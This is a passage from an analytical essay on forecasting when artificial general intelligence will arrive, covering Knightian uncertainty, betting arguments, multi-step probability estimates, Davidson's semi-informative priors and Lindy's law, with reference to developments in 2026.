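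The rate can also change. An iodine atom's half-life is fixed, but a problem will probably be solved sooner if ten thousand people work on it than if ten do. MacIntyre lists three further sources of unpredictability in human affairs, all of which affect timing: people have not yet made some of the relevant decisions, rivals try to mislead one another, and accidents happen. For AGI, the decisions include how much money companies will spend and whether governments will stop them. Companies also have reasons to hide how much progress they have made.

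A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to destroy capitalism and take steps to prevent it. Similarly, a government that believed AGI was five years away might fund research to speed it up or try to ban it.

None of this makes a rate impossible to estimate. Insurers can estimate how often car accidents happen, even though roads, cars and drivers all change, because they have millions of accidents to count and can correct last year's mistakes. Radically new ideas in AI are few and differ greatly from one another. Popper, MacIntyre and Deutsch have not shown that such ideas can't have a probability, but the atom analogy doesn't show that anyone knows what it is.

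### Risk, uncertainty and feelings

Economists call this predicament "uncertainty", which Frank Knight distinguished from "risk" in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases in which people can work out the chances, either from the structure of the situation, as with dice, or by counting similar cases. In one of his examples, a champagne producer knows roughly what share of bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others, such as a manufacturer's decision about whether to expand a factory. The manufacturer still has to form an estimate, and may even estimate how far to trust it, but has no records of similar factories to check it against.

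John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in a 1937 article. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention, and he wrote that there was "no scientific basis" for calculating any probability of such things. Roulette was not uncertain in this sense. The European war began two and a half years later, but Keynes had said only that nobody could calculate its probability, not that it was unlikely.

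Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply this kind of objection to AI. They object to basing public policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because governments have to justify what they impose on people. They do not object to academic forecasting, and they accept that forecasting may help companies. They think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

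The first is inductive, which means working from past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

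The second is deductive, which means working from a trusted model. Their example is asteroid risk. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often very large ones occur. No comparable model exists for AI. Some forecasters, such as Moravec, have assumed that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far weaker than anything in the asteroid calculation.

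That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their evidence is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

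A good track record could justify trusting somebody's judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can have one in forecasting extinction. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Assuming the true probabilities are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better forecaster by Brier score with 95% confidence if the two answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 80,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could collect.

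This difficulty comes from very small probabilities, so it matters much less for AGI timelines. Many forecasts of AGI within the next few decades fall between 30% and 70%, and it takes only about fourteen questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 30% from one who says 70%. The inductive objection is also weaker, because people have seen many inventions arrive and have watched AI improve for seventy years, whereas nobody has seen AI cause an extinction or anything close to it.

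Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections does apply to AGI timelines. Skill at forecasting one kind of question may not extend to another, so nobody should believe a prediction that aliens will land within a year just because the forecaster has an excellent record on elections. Similarly, a forecaster who does well on next year's AI systems may have no special skill at forecasting AGI. They also argue that calling a probability subjective excuses the forecaster from explaining it but doesn't remove the need for evidence. That seems right for timelines as well as for extinction.

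### What a bet reveals

Keynes added in his article that people have to act even when they cannot calculate. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, base a reply on this. A foundation that spends all its money on twenty-year research programmes is acting as though AGI probably won't make them pointless before they finish, so it has made a judgment about timing even if it never writes down a number.

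Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti put the argument in terms of bets in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and nothing otherwise. If Carla is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $40, she is treating the chance as 40%. Suppose she would also pay $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI does *not* arrive by then. A trader can sell her both for $110. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she is certain to lose $10. She can rule out such losses only if her prices follow the rules of probability, which here require the two prices to add up to $100.

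People who say they have no idea about a future technology often turn out to have some idea when they have to choose between bets on it. Given a choice between $100 if a commercial fusion plant opens within a month and $100 if none does, most people know enough to prefer the second.

The betting argument makes Carla's numbers consistent but not necessarily accurate. She could price the two tickets at $99 and $1, or at $1 and $99, and no trader could guarantee a profit from her in either case. So the Bayesian reply refutes the claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint. A minister who bans a product has to justify the probability behind the ban, and its consistency with the minister's other numbers isn't enough.

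Walker told Deutsch that Leonard Savage, who developed the standard Bayesian theory of decisions, thought it sensible only in "small worlds", where people can consider every possibility before they act. In a large world, such as a national economy, they have to deal with some possibilities as they come up. Deutsch had just said that he wasn't aware of disagreeing with Bayesian decision theory, but he agreed with Walker that Bayesians wrongly act as if they had solved the problem of induction, which is how past cases could justify a general conclusion. He objects to the idea that science advances by raising the probability of theories. Anyone can list the possible answers to when AGI will arrive (each future year, and never), but the events that would make one year more likely than another belong to a large world, and nobody can list them.

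### Equally likely, but in what units?

If Carla has no evidence, she could treat every possibility as equally likely. Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he also showed that it can give contradictory probabilities because people can divide up the possibilities in different ways.

Suppose Carla is sure that AGI will arrive within twenty years, as soon as computers are powerful enough. She also knows that computing power will double every year for the first ten years, then only twice more in the following ten as money runs short. It will therefore double twelve times and end up 4,096 times as large as today. She has no idea which year AGI will arrive in or how much computing power it needs. Her chance of AGI in the first ten years depends on what she treats as equally likely:

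| Equally likely | Chance of AGI in the first ten years |
|---|---|
| Each year | 10 of 20 years, or 50% |
| Each doubling of computing power | 10 of 12 doublings, or 83% |
| Each equal increase in computing power | 1,023 of 4,095 units, or 25% |

In the last row, computing power is measured in units of the amount available today. It grows from 1 unit to 1,024 in the first ten years and to 4,096 by the end, so most of the increase comes late. The three answers range from 25% to 83%, although all of them express complete ignorance about the same event. Carla could choose between them if she knew how the abilities of AI systems depend on computing power. For instance, if each doubling brought a similar improvement, the middle row would be the natural choice. But she would then be using knowledge about AI, so she could no longer claim to be working from ignorance alone.

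Some forecasters give AGI a 10% chance within ten years because, they say, nobody knows enough to go lower. *Thoughts on short timelines* applies the same reasoning to other events they know little about. Advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a breakdown of the world's financial system would each get 10% too. With twenty such events, all independent, the chance of at least one within the decade is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Far fewer than 88% of past decades have had upheavals on that scale. The post suggests that an ignorant forecaster should perhaps give each event a much lower probability.

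The calculation is a good reason not to assign a 10% probability automatically, but it doesn't show that 10% is too high for AGI in particular, because the twenty events need not be equally likely. The same post put the chance of AGI by late 2028 at no more than 1–2%. Its main argument for that figure was that AI was progressing too slowly, which is evidence people can dispute.

### A range instead of a number

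People who find a single number too precise can give a range of probabilities instead. Theories of imprecise probability represent an opinion as a set of probability distributions. Carla might refuse to pay more than $20 for the ticket on AGI by 2035 and refuse to sell it for less than $60. Between those prices, she wouldn't trade. She avoids a guaranteed loss just as well as someone with one price, so the betting argument doesn't show that she must choose a single figure.

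Many people bet in this way, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people choose the first urn when the prize is for drawing red, and again when it is for drawing black. If they were using a single probability for each colour in the second urn, both would have to be below 50%, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100%. A range such as 30% to 70% for each colour fits their choices if they are also cautious. Some theorists consider these choices a mistake, and others consider them a sensible response to missing information.

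A range can still guide decisions. Suppose an official takes both Davidson's 8% and Kokotajlo's 76% seriously and, ignoring their different definitions, puts the chance of AGI by about 2036 somewhere between them. She is considering three projects, each of which would save $100 million if AGI arrives by then and nothing otherwise. She should fund a project that costs $5 million, because it is worthwhile at any chance above 5%. She should reject one that costs $80 million, because the chance would have to be above 80%. A $30 million project is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30%, which is within her range, so better evidence about timing would be valuable. If she had used a single estimate of 40%, she would have funded that project without seeing how uncertain the decision was.

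But someone still has to choose the ends of the range. The official could try to avoid this by admitting every possible opinion, giving her a range of 0% to 100%. Her set would include people certain that AGI will arrive by 2036 and people certain that it won't. No evidence about AI's progress would change either group's minds, so her range would stay at 0% to 100% until AGI arrived or the deadline passed. To learn anything, she has to leave some opinions out at the start, and she needs a reason for doing so.

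### What follows from not knowing

The reader who replied to *Against AGI Timelines* that there is no default forecast therefore had good grounds, because the probability can change greatly without any new information about AI. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AGI is between 1 and 1,000 years away. If she treats each year as equally likely, the chance that it arrives within ten years is about 1%. If she is unsure even of the order of magnitude, she might treat 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 as equally likely, and the chance becomes one in three. With the same method, an upper limit of 100 years raises it to one in two, and a limit of a million years lowers it to one in six.

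In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could foresee where AI would lead, just as nobody had foreseen the effects of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it. The blogger Scott Alexander accused him of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. Their dispute was about danger, but people make the same mistake about dates when they reason that nobody knows how to build AGI, so it must be a long way off.

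Alexander suggested that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and that anyone who wants a different figure has to argue for it. That can't work as a general rule for dates, because giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 would leave no chance of it arriving in between. But his demand for an argument is reasonable, and it applies equally to people who expect AGI within five years and people who say it is at least thirty years away. Someone who expects a long wait could argue that ideas of the size AGI needs have usually taken decades to find, but she would then be relying on a base rate, which premise 3 does not allow.

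## Estimates built from guessed steps

A forecaster who distrusts every reference class can still split the path to AGI into steps, guess the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. Experts do better on problems they can split into parts, but nobody knows the true parts of AGI, so the forecaster has to guess the steps as well as their probabilities.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses this method to estimate a 0.4% chance. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They entered the essay in a contest whose judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%. The contest used a strict definition, under which AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean at most $25 an hour, with enough AI at work to transform the economy. A system as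 clever as any person but too expensive to replace most workers would not count, though they think such a system may well come sooner.

### Ten steps

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column gives their rougher estimates for the end of the century.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | not needed |
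| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not delay AGI past the date | 70% | 90% |
| Early AGIs do not cause such a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 95% |
| War does not | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
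| A severe depression does not | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The estimate includes a step about learning because people take 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work, mostly by doing things and seeing what happens. A robot chef who bakes a hundred soufflés, improving the recipe after each one, can't finish much sooner than a human chef. If somebody invented the right algorithms in 2035 and AGI then had to learn at human speed, it would miss the deadline. If the deadline were 2100, there would be plenty of time and the step would be unnecessary.

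The lowest number, 16%, comes from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, about 100,000 times the figure in Bio Anchors. On 2023 chips, this would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the cost has to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect better chips to cut it by a factor of 10 to 100. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain. They have little idea how much it will need, so they give equal probability to ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation or less to 100,000 times as much or more. If they divided that range by ten, the 16% would rise to about 26%.

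### How the steps looked in late 2026

It is too early to settle any of the ten steps, but events have tested some of the reasoning behind them. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars without affecting taxi drivers' jobs, and they doubted that AI would match human drivers on cost and quality even by 2043. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. That same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. The pair had named rare situations like this as one reason for slow progress, along with the time and money needed to learn from real driving.

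They were also right that AI would help radiologists before it replaced them. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026).

Robots are still far from the scale required by the essay's rough calculation, about 40 million new robots a year at up to $200,000 each. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but this was only a proof of concept.

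The cost estimate looks much too pessimistic. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Working unaided, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. At $250,000 an hour, $2,400 would buy 35 seconds of human-level AGI, or a little over a minute if chips have improved since 2023 as fast as the pair expected. These agents are not AGI, and the abilities they lack may be expensive. But a lot of skilled work evidently needs far less computation than an estimate based on the brain's neurons would imply.

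Money for chips and power has also been easier to find than they expected. They thought a single company might struggle to raise $100 billion for such a speculative project. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending that year, although not all of it is for AI.

This evidence supports higher probabilities for the steps on running costs and on chips and power. But raising the first from 16% to 60% and the second from 46% to 80% would still give an overall chance of only 2.6%.

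### Why the answer is so small

If ten steps each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. It rises to about 11% at 80% each, and to about 35% at 90%. Each step needs a probability above 93% for the overall chance to be even. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds".

A low estimate may be correct, since some goals do require many things to go right. Small errors in the inputs also don't explain the low result here. If each of the ten probabilities were multiplied by 1.5, up to a limit of 100%, the result would still be only 8%.

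Multiplication also works well in ordinary business. An online shop might know that 20% of visitors look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, so 1% of visitors buy something. The shop measures each rate only among people who have reached that stage, so each rate already reflects the earlier steps. But nobody can measure how often companies build enough chips once they have invented AGI, so a forecaster has to imagine that world and guess.

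### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky called it the "multiple-stage fallacy" to list many stages, give each a middling probability and trust the tiny product. This can make almost any event look unlikely, including ones that go on to happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves cite the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages at which Trump's campaign might fail and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five such stages is probably strong, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

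The effect can be very large. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will progress quickly over the next twenty years. If it does, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 30% chance. Anyone who considers a step on its own will give it 60%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The correct answer is

½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%.

Each success is evidence that progress is fast, so it raises the chance that the next step will succeed. The first step has a 60% chance. If every earlier step has succeeded, the second has a 75% chance, the third 84%, and the last nearly 90%.

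Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did take earlier successes into account. They say the probability they give for chips and power would be substantially lower if they had not already assumed progress towards AGI. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, because they expect AGI to alarm governments.

They seem to have done this unevenly, though. They estimate from history that a depression has a 10% chance of happening within twenty years, then use the same 10% for a world on course for cheap AGI. Their estimate for war depends largely on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But by that step they have already assumed an enormous expansion of chip production, and much of the new capacity could be elsewhere. Sanders later accepted that they may have relied too heavily on where the factories are today.

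Another objection is that a forecaster who requires every step to succeed ignores other ways of reaching the goal. An average student might have an even chance of beating the class average in each of five exams. She would also have an even chance of beating it in total, because a good result in one exam can make up for a bad one in another. A forecaster who required her to beat it in all five would give her a chance of 1 in 32. Similarly, better algorithms could reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, or make up for clumsy robots. The pair allow for some of this, since their cost estimate combines the efficiency of algorithms with that of chips. They also invite readers who think a step is unnecessary, such as the one about robots, to set its probability to 100%.

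But five of their ten steps concern events that could delay AGI, and none concerns events that could speed it up. Critics have suggested several, including an international race to build AGI, an investment boom, and an early AGI too expensive for ordinary work but good enough at science to make key discoveries. Suppose each of these three has a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI before 2043 when it would otherwise have come later. Together they would raise the overall estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the estimate becomes about 3%. These figures are guesses too, and 5% may be too high if AGI would otherwise arrive decades after 2043. Sanders agreed that including such events gives much higher numbers and called it reasonable to do so.

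The pair's best defence is the 41% they get for 2100, which shows that their method can give a high answer when the individual steps are likely. It doesn't show that they chose the right steps or probabilities for 2043. They also argue that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks, because they can describe twenty ways for transformative AGI not to arrive by 2043 and only two ways for it to arrive by then. They concede that somebody else could describe the reverse. The count depends on how finely people divide the possibilities, just as Carla's answer depended on whether she counted years or doublings.

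The objections justify an estimate several times higher than 0.4%, perhaps more than ten times, but they don't supply a better number. They also leave open whether AGI on a less demanding definition will arrive by 2043. The essay's 60% estimate for algorithms may be the most relevant figure for that question.

### Six missing abilities

Bouchard also guesses at the parts of AGI, listing six unsolved problems without assigning them probabilities: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability.

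AGI may not need every guessed step. People who have been blind from birth can be as intelligent as anyone else, so a mind can be general without learning from video, although a robot might need to. Poor data efficiency also matters less for software than for people, because developers can train one system on a vast number of examples and then copy it freely, whereas each surgeon has to train for years. Continual learning is harder to do without, because an assistant who forgot each day's work would be little use in most jobs. Frequent retraining and written notes might make up for part of the loss.

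The problems also overlap. Learning from a few examples is a kind of generalization, since the learner has to apply them to new cases. Poor generalization also makes systems unreliable, as when a driverless car meets an unusual road closure. Suppose someone gave each problem a 50% chance of being solved by 2036. The chance of solving all six would be 1.6% if they were independent, but 50% if a single discovery would solve them all. We can't tell from the list which figure is closer to the truth.

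By late 2026, progress on the six was uneven. Planning had clearly improved. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, double the 23% in March. Success on long tasks is also evidence of better reliability. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task only 37% of the time. Agents that regularly complete long tasks must therefore make very few mistakes or notice and correct them.

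They were still unreliable in other ways. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Bouchard's example for generalization is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th. The systems that got full marks on the new problems at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad could generalize much better, at least within mathematics. But in November, Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, and in research they tended to reuse existing ideas.

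Robots and driverless cars could act on camera images, but only in limited settings. Data efficiency and continual learning had the least public evidence of progress. Developers still trained models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, then released them with fixed weights.

So Bouchard was wrong to see no progress, but even an accurate account of progress is hard to turn into a date. Researchers solve a problem like reliability gradually, by reducing the rate of errors, and nobody knows how low that rate has to be for AGI.

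### How errors combine

A calculation built from rough guesses can give a useful answer if none of the guesses is too far off. This kind of calculation is called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Suppose someone wants to know how many dentists work in a country. She guesses that it has 60 million people, that two-thirds of them see a dentist, that these people average 1.5 visits a year, that a visit lasts half an hour, and that a dentist treats patients for 1,500 hours a year. From these guesses, she calculates that the country has 20,000 dentists.

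Suppose that each of her five guesses is typically wrong by a factor of two, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If all five errors pushed the answer in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 32. Usually some of them will cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, independent errors combine in the same way as the uncertain lengths of the five tasks in the earlier project:

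√5 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.67, and 10^0.67 ≈ 4.7.

Her answer will therefore typically be wrong by a factor of about 4.7, which is good for a calculation that needs no research. A forecaster who is optimistic or pessimistic about everything will do worse, because her errors won't be independent.

If one of the five guesses could be wrong by a factor of 10,000, the typical error in the answer becomes a factor of about 11,000. Knowing the other four quantities exactly would reduce it only to 10,000. If the forecaster has no idea how wrong that guess might be, she can't put any limit on the total error.

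The amount of computation that AGI needs is a quantity of this kind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider ten possibilities that cover an enormous range, but the ends of that range are also guesses. As with Moravec's forecast, how far an error moves the date depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper. If the amount available per dollar grows by 27% a year, the rate they estimate for recent chips, an error of a factor of 10,000 moves the date by nearly forty years. If better algorithms and chips together cut the cost tenfold every year, the same error moves the date by only four years.

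## Base rates for breakthroughs

A forecaster who cannot name the steps to AGI can treat the whole effort as one long attempt and ask how often such attempts succeed. She only needs to know how long people have been trying without success. This method is incompatible with premise 3 of the critics' argument, that past cases cannot stand in for the missing parts.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a run of failures. Suppose each year of research has the same chance *p* of producing AGI, and nobody knows what *p* is. Laplace's approach is to treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values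 of *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

By the same formula, the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1), the chance of *n* failures in a row, gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance that research fails again next year after *n* failures. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

Most accounts date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of getting it in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of failing for another ten years is

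71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

since nearly everything cancels. That is about 88%, which leaves a 12% chance of AGI within ten years.

These modest-looking figures depend on an odd assumption. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that Laplace's rule implies researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a forecaster in 1956 could have known this without knowing anything about AI. The result also depends on the unit of time, since counting months instead of years raises the chance of success in the first ten years from 91% to 99%. A forecaster who starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 70 failures, because those failures are her only reason for doubt.

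### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps Laplace's arithmetic and changes the starting point. Laplace's rule works as though somebody had already seen one success and one failure before research began. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success and adds many more imaginary failures. With 299 of them, the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/300. He calls this the first-trial probability. If it is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is

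*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. With *N* at 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 10/379, or about 2.6%. This is roughly a fifth of the chance under Laplace's rule.

The lower starting point also makes the 70 years of failure matter less. Under Laplace's rule, they cut the annual chance from 1/2 to 1/72. If the chance started at 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370, because someone who didn't expect AGI soon learns little from its failure to arrive early. In Davidson's framework, a forecaster who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% was mainly expressing a belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries. His own figure of 1/300 reflects such a belief, since it implies a 50% chance that AGI would take more than 299 years of research.

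Davidson chose 1/300 after looking at four reference classes. In the table, the last column applies his formula to the ten years from 2026.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/3000 to 1/50, with 1/300 as a cautious estimate | 0.3% to 8%, with 2.6% as a cautious estimate |
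| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 | Below 6% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | 1/170 | 4% |

Davidson considers the scientific fields the most relevant class and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures have the best data. The 11 successes are a biased sample because they leave out the fields that failed, and he tries to allow for this with a cautious estimate. The class of current projects guards against giving a generous probability to every conceivable upheaval. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could choose a first-trial probability that differs from his by a factor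 of three or more.

### What counts as an attempt

Counting calendar years treats 1960, when only a few people worked on AI, as equal to 2020. Davidson therefore also tried counting research. In this version, each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He took 4.3% a year as the growth of a typical field, and about 11% as the growth of AI research, based on the number of published papers. A year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years up to 2020 become about 159, and the 16 years from then to 2036 become about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore

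40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%,

which is about twice the figure from calendar years.

In a further version, he counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. By his estimates, that quantity grew by about eighteen factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, and would grow by another three to six by 2036. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 depend heavily on which version he uses:

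| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for computing power is high partly because Davidson gave half the weight in that version to the view that serious attempts at AGI began only when computers became roughly as powerful as a brain. To reach an overall answer, he gave each version a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He set the weights by intuition. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100.

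If AGI takes several steps in sequence, the chance of success can't have been the same in 1957 as in 2020. Davidson tested models with sequential steps. They gave much lower chances than his main model in the early decades but later came within a factor of two of it, because nobody knows how many steps are left and there could be just one.

A more serious limitation is how little evidence the method uses. Davidson asks what someone should believe if she went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much research and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. She would never have heard of chatbots, or of AI systems that got full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out such evidence made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI, but by late 2026 it could easily make them too low. He meant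 the 8% as a starting point that forecasters should adjust with other evidence.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen, uses even less information. Suppose somebody comes across a thing at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the thing is *a* years old, it will last at least *t* more years only if those *a* years make up no more than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of its whole life. So

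P(lasting *t* more years) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

If something has lasted *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). Something that has lasted 50 years therefore has an even chance of lasting another 50.

Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the idea with geysers. A walker who knows nothing about geysers passes one with a sign saying it last erupted ten minutes ago. The formula gives a 60/70, or 86%, chance that it erupts within the next hour. If the sign says 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

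Lindy's law gives a 10/80 chance of AGI in the next ten years, almost the same as the 10/81 from Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule turns into Lindy's law as the length of each attempt shrinks from years to days to seconds. Lindy's law therefore has the fault that Davidson found in Laplace's rule, in a more extreme form. One day after the Dartmouth workshop began, it would have given researchers an 88% chance of building AGI within the following week.

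Alexander avoids this problem by applying the law to new ideas in AI, which have arrived before, rather than to AGI. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, he assumes for the sake of argument that large language models will never become AGI and that AGI first requires an advance as important as the transformer. The transformer was then nine years old, so under the law the chance of an equally large advance within *t* years is *t*/(9 + *t*), which reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. If AGI instead needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the age is 16 years and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

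So he argues that even people who insist AGI needs a new paradigm should give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. Many people who think language models are enough expect AGI at about the same time. He also doesn't expect a long delay between the new idea and AGI. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger systems, and they could now apply enormous computing power to a new idea almost at once.

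The geyser essay uses the same formula to estimate how long AI's current rapid progress will last. If the trend began in 2019, it was seven years old, and the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%. Alexander presents this as a default for people who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress. He thinks a forecaster who understands what drives a trend should use that understanding instead.

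### Why this curve, and which class?

Lindy's law assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond a total age *T* is proportional to 1/*T*. Alexander uses it for AI, but says in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that he doesn't know what it would mean there. For many things it is plainly wrong. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticizes the rule of J. Richard Gott, the astrophysicist who made the random-moment argument well known. It notes that on 27 May 1993, when Gott was 46.3 years old, his formula gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139. The formula ignores what everyone knows about how long people live, and the paper argues that such knowledge belongs in the forecast from the start. Davidson's first-trial probability does this for AGI by building in the fact that ambitious research is slow.

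Even people who accept a Pareto distribution have to decide how steep it is, because more than one version fits the idea that things last about as long again as they already have. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, assumes that the *average* remaining life is proportional to age. Alexander's version has no finite average, because a few extremely long lifetimes push it to infinity. If the average remaining life equals the present age *a*, the chance of lasting *t* more years is (*a*/(*a* + *t*))². The chance of another advance like the transformer then reaches 25% after 1.4 years and 50% after less than four, compared with three and nine years in Alexander's version.

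The estimate also depends on which past advances count as comparable, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the reasoning models of 2024. If they were as large an advance as the transformer, the last such advance was two years old, and the chance of another reaches 25% in eight months. A forecaster could instead use the gaps between advances. Alexander's list has modern deep learning arriving 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network. If advances of that size come at a steady rate of one every 43 years, the chance of another reaches 25% in about twelve years instead of Alexander's five. This estimate uses only one gap, just as Alexander's uses only one date.

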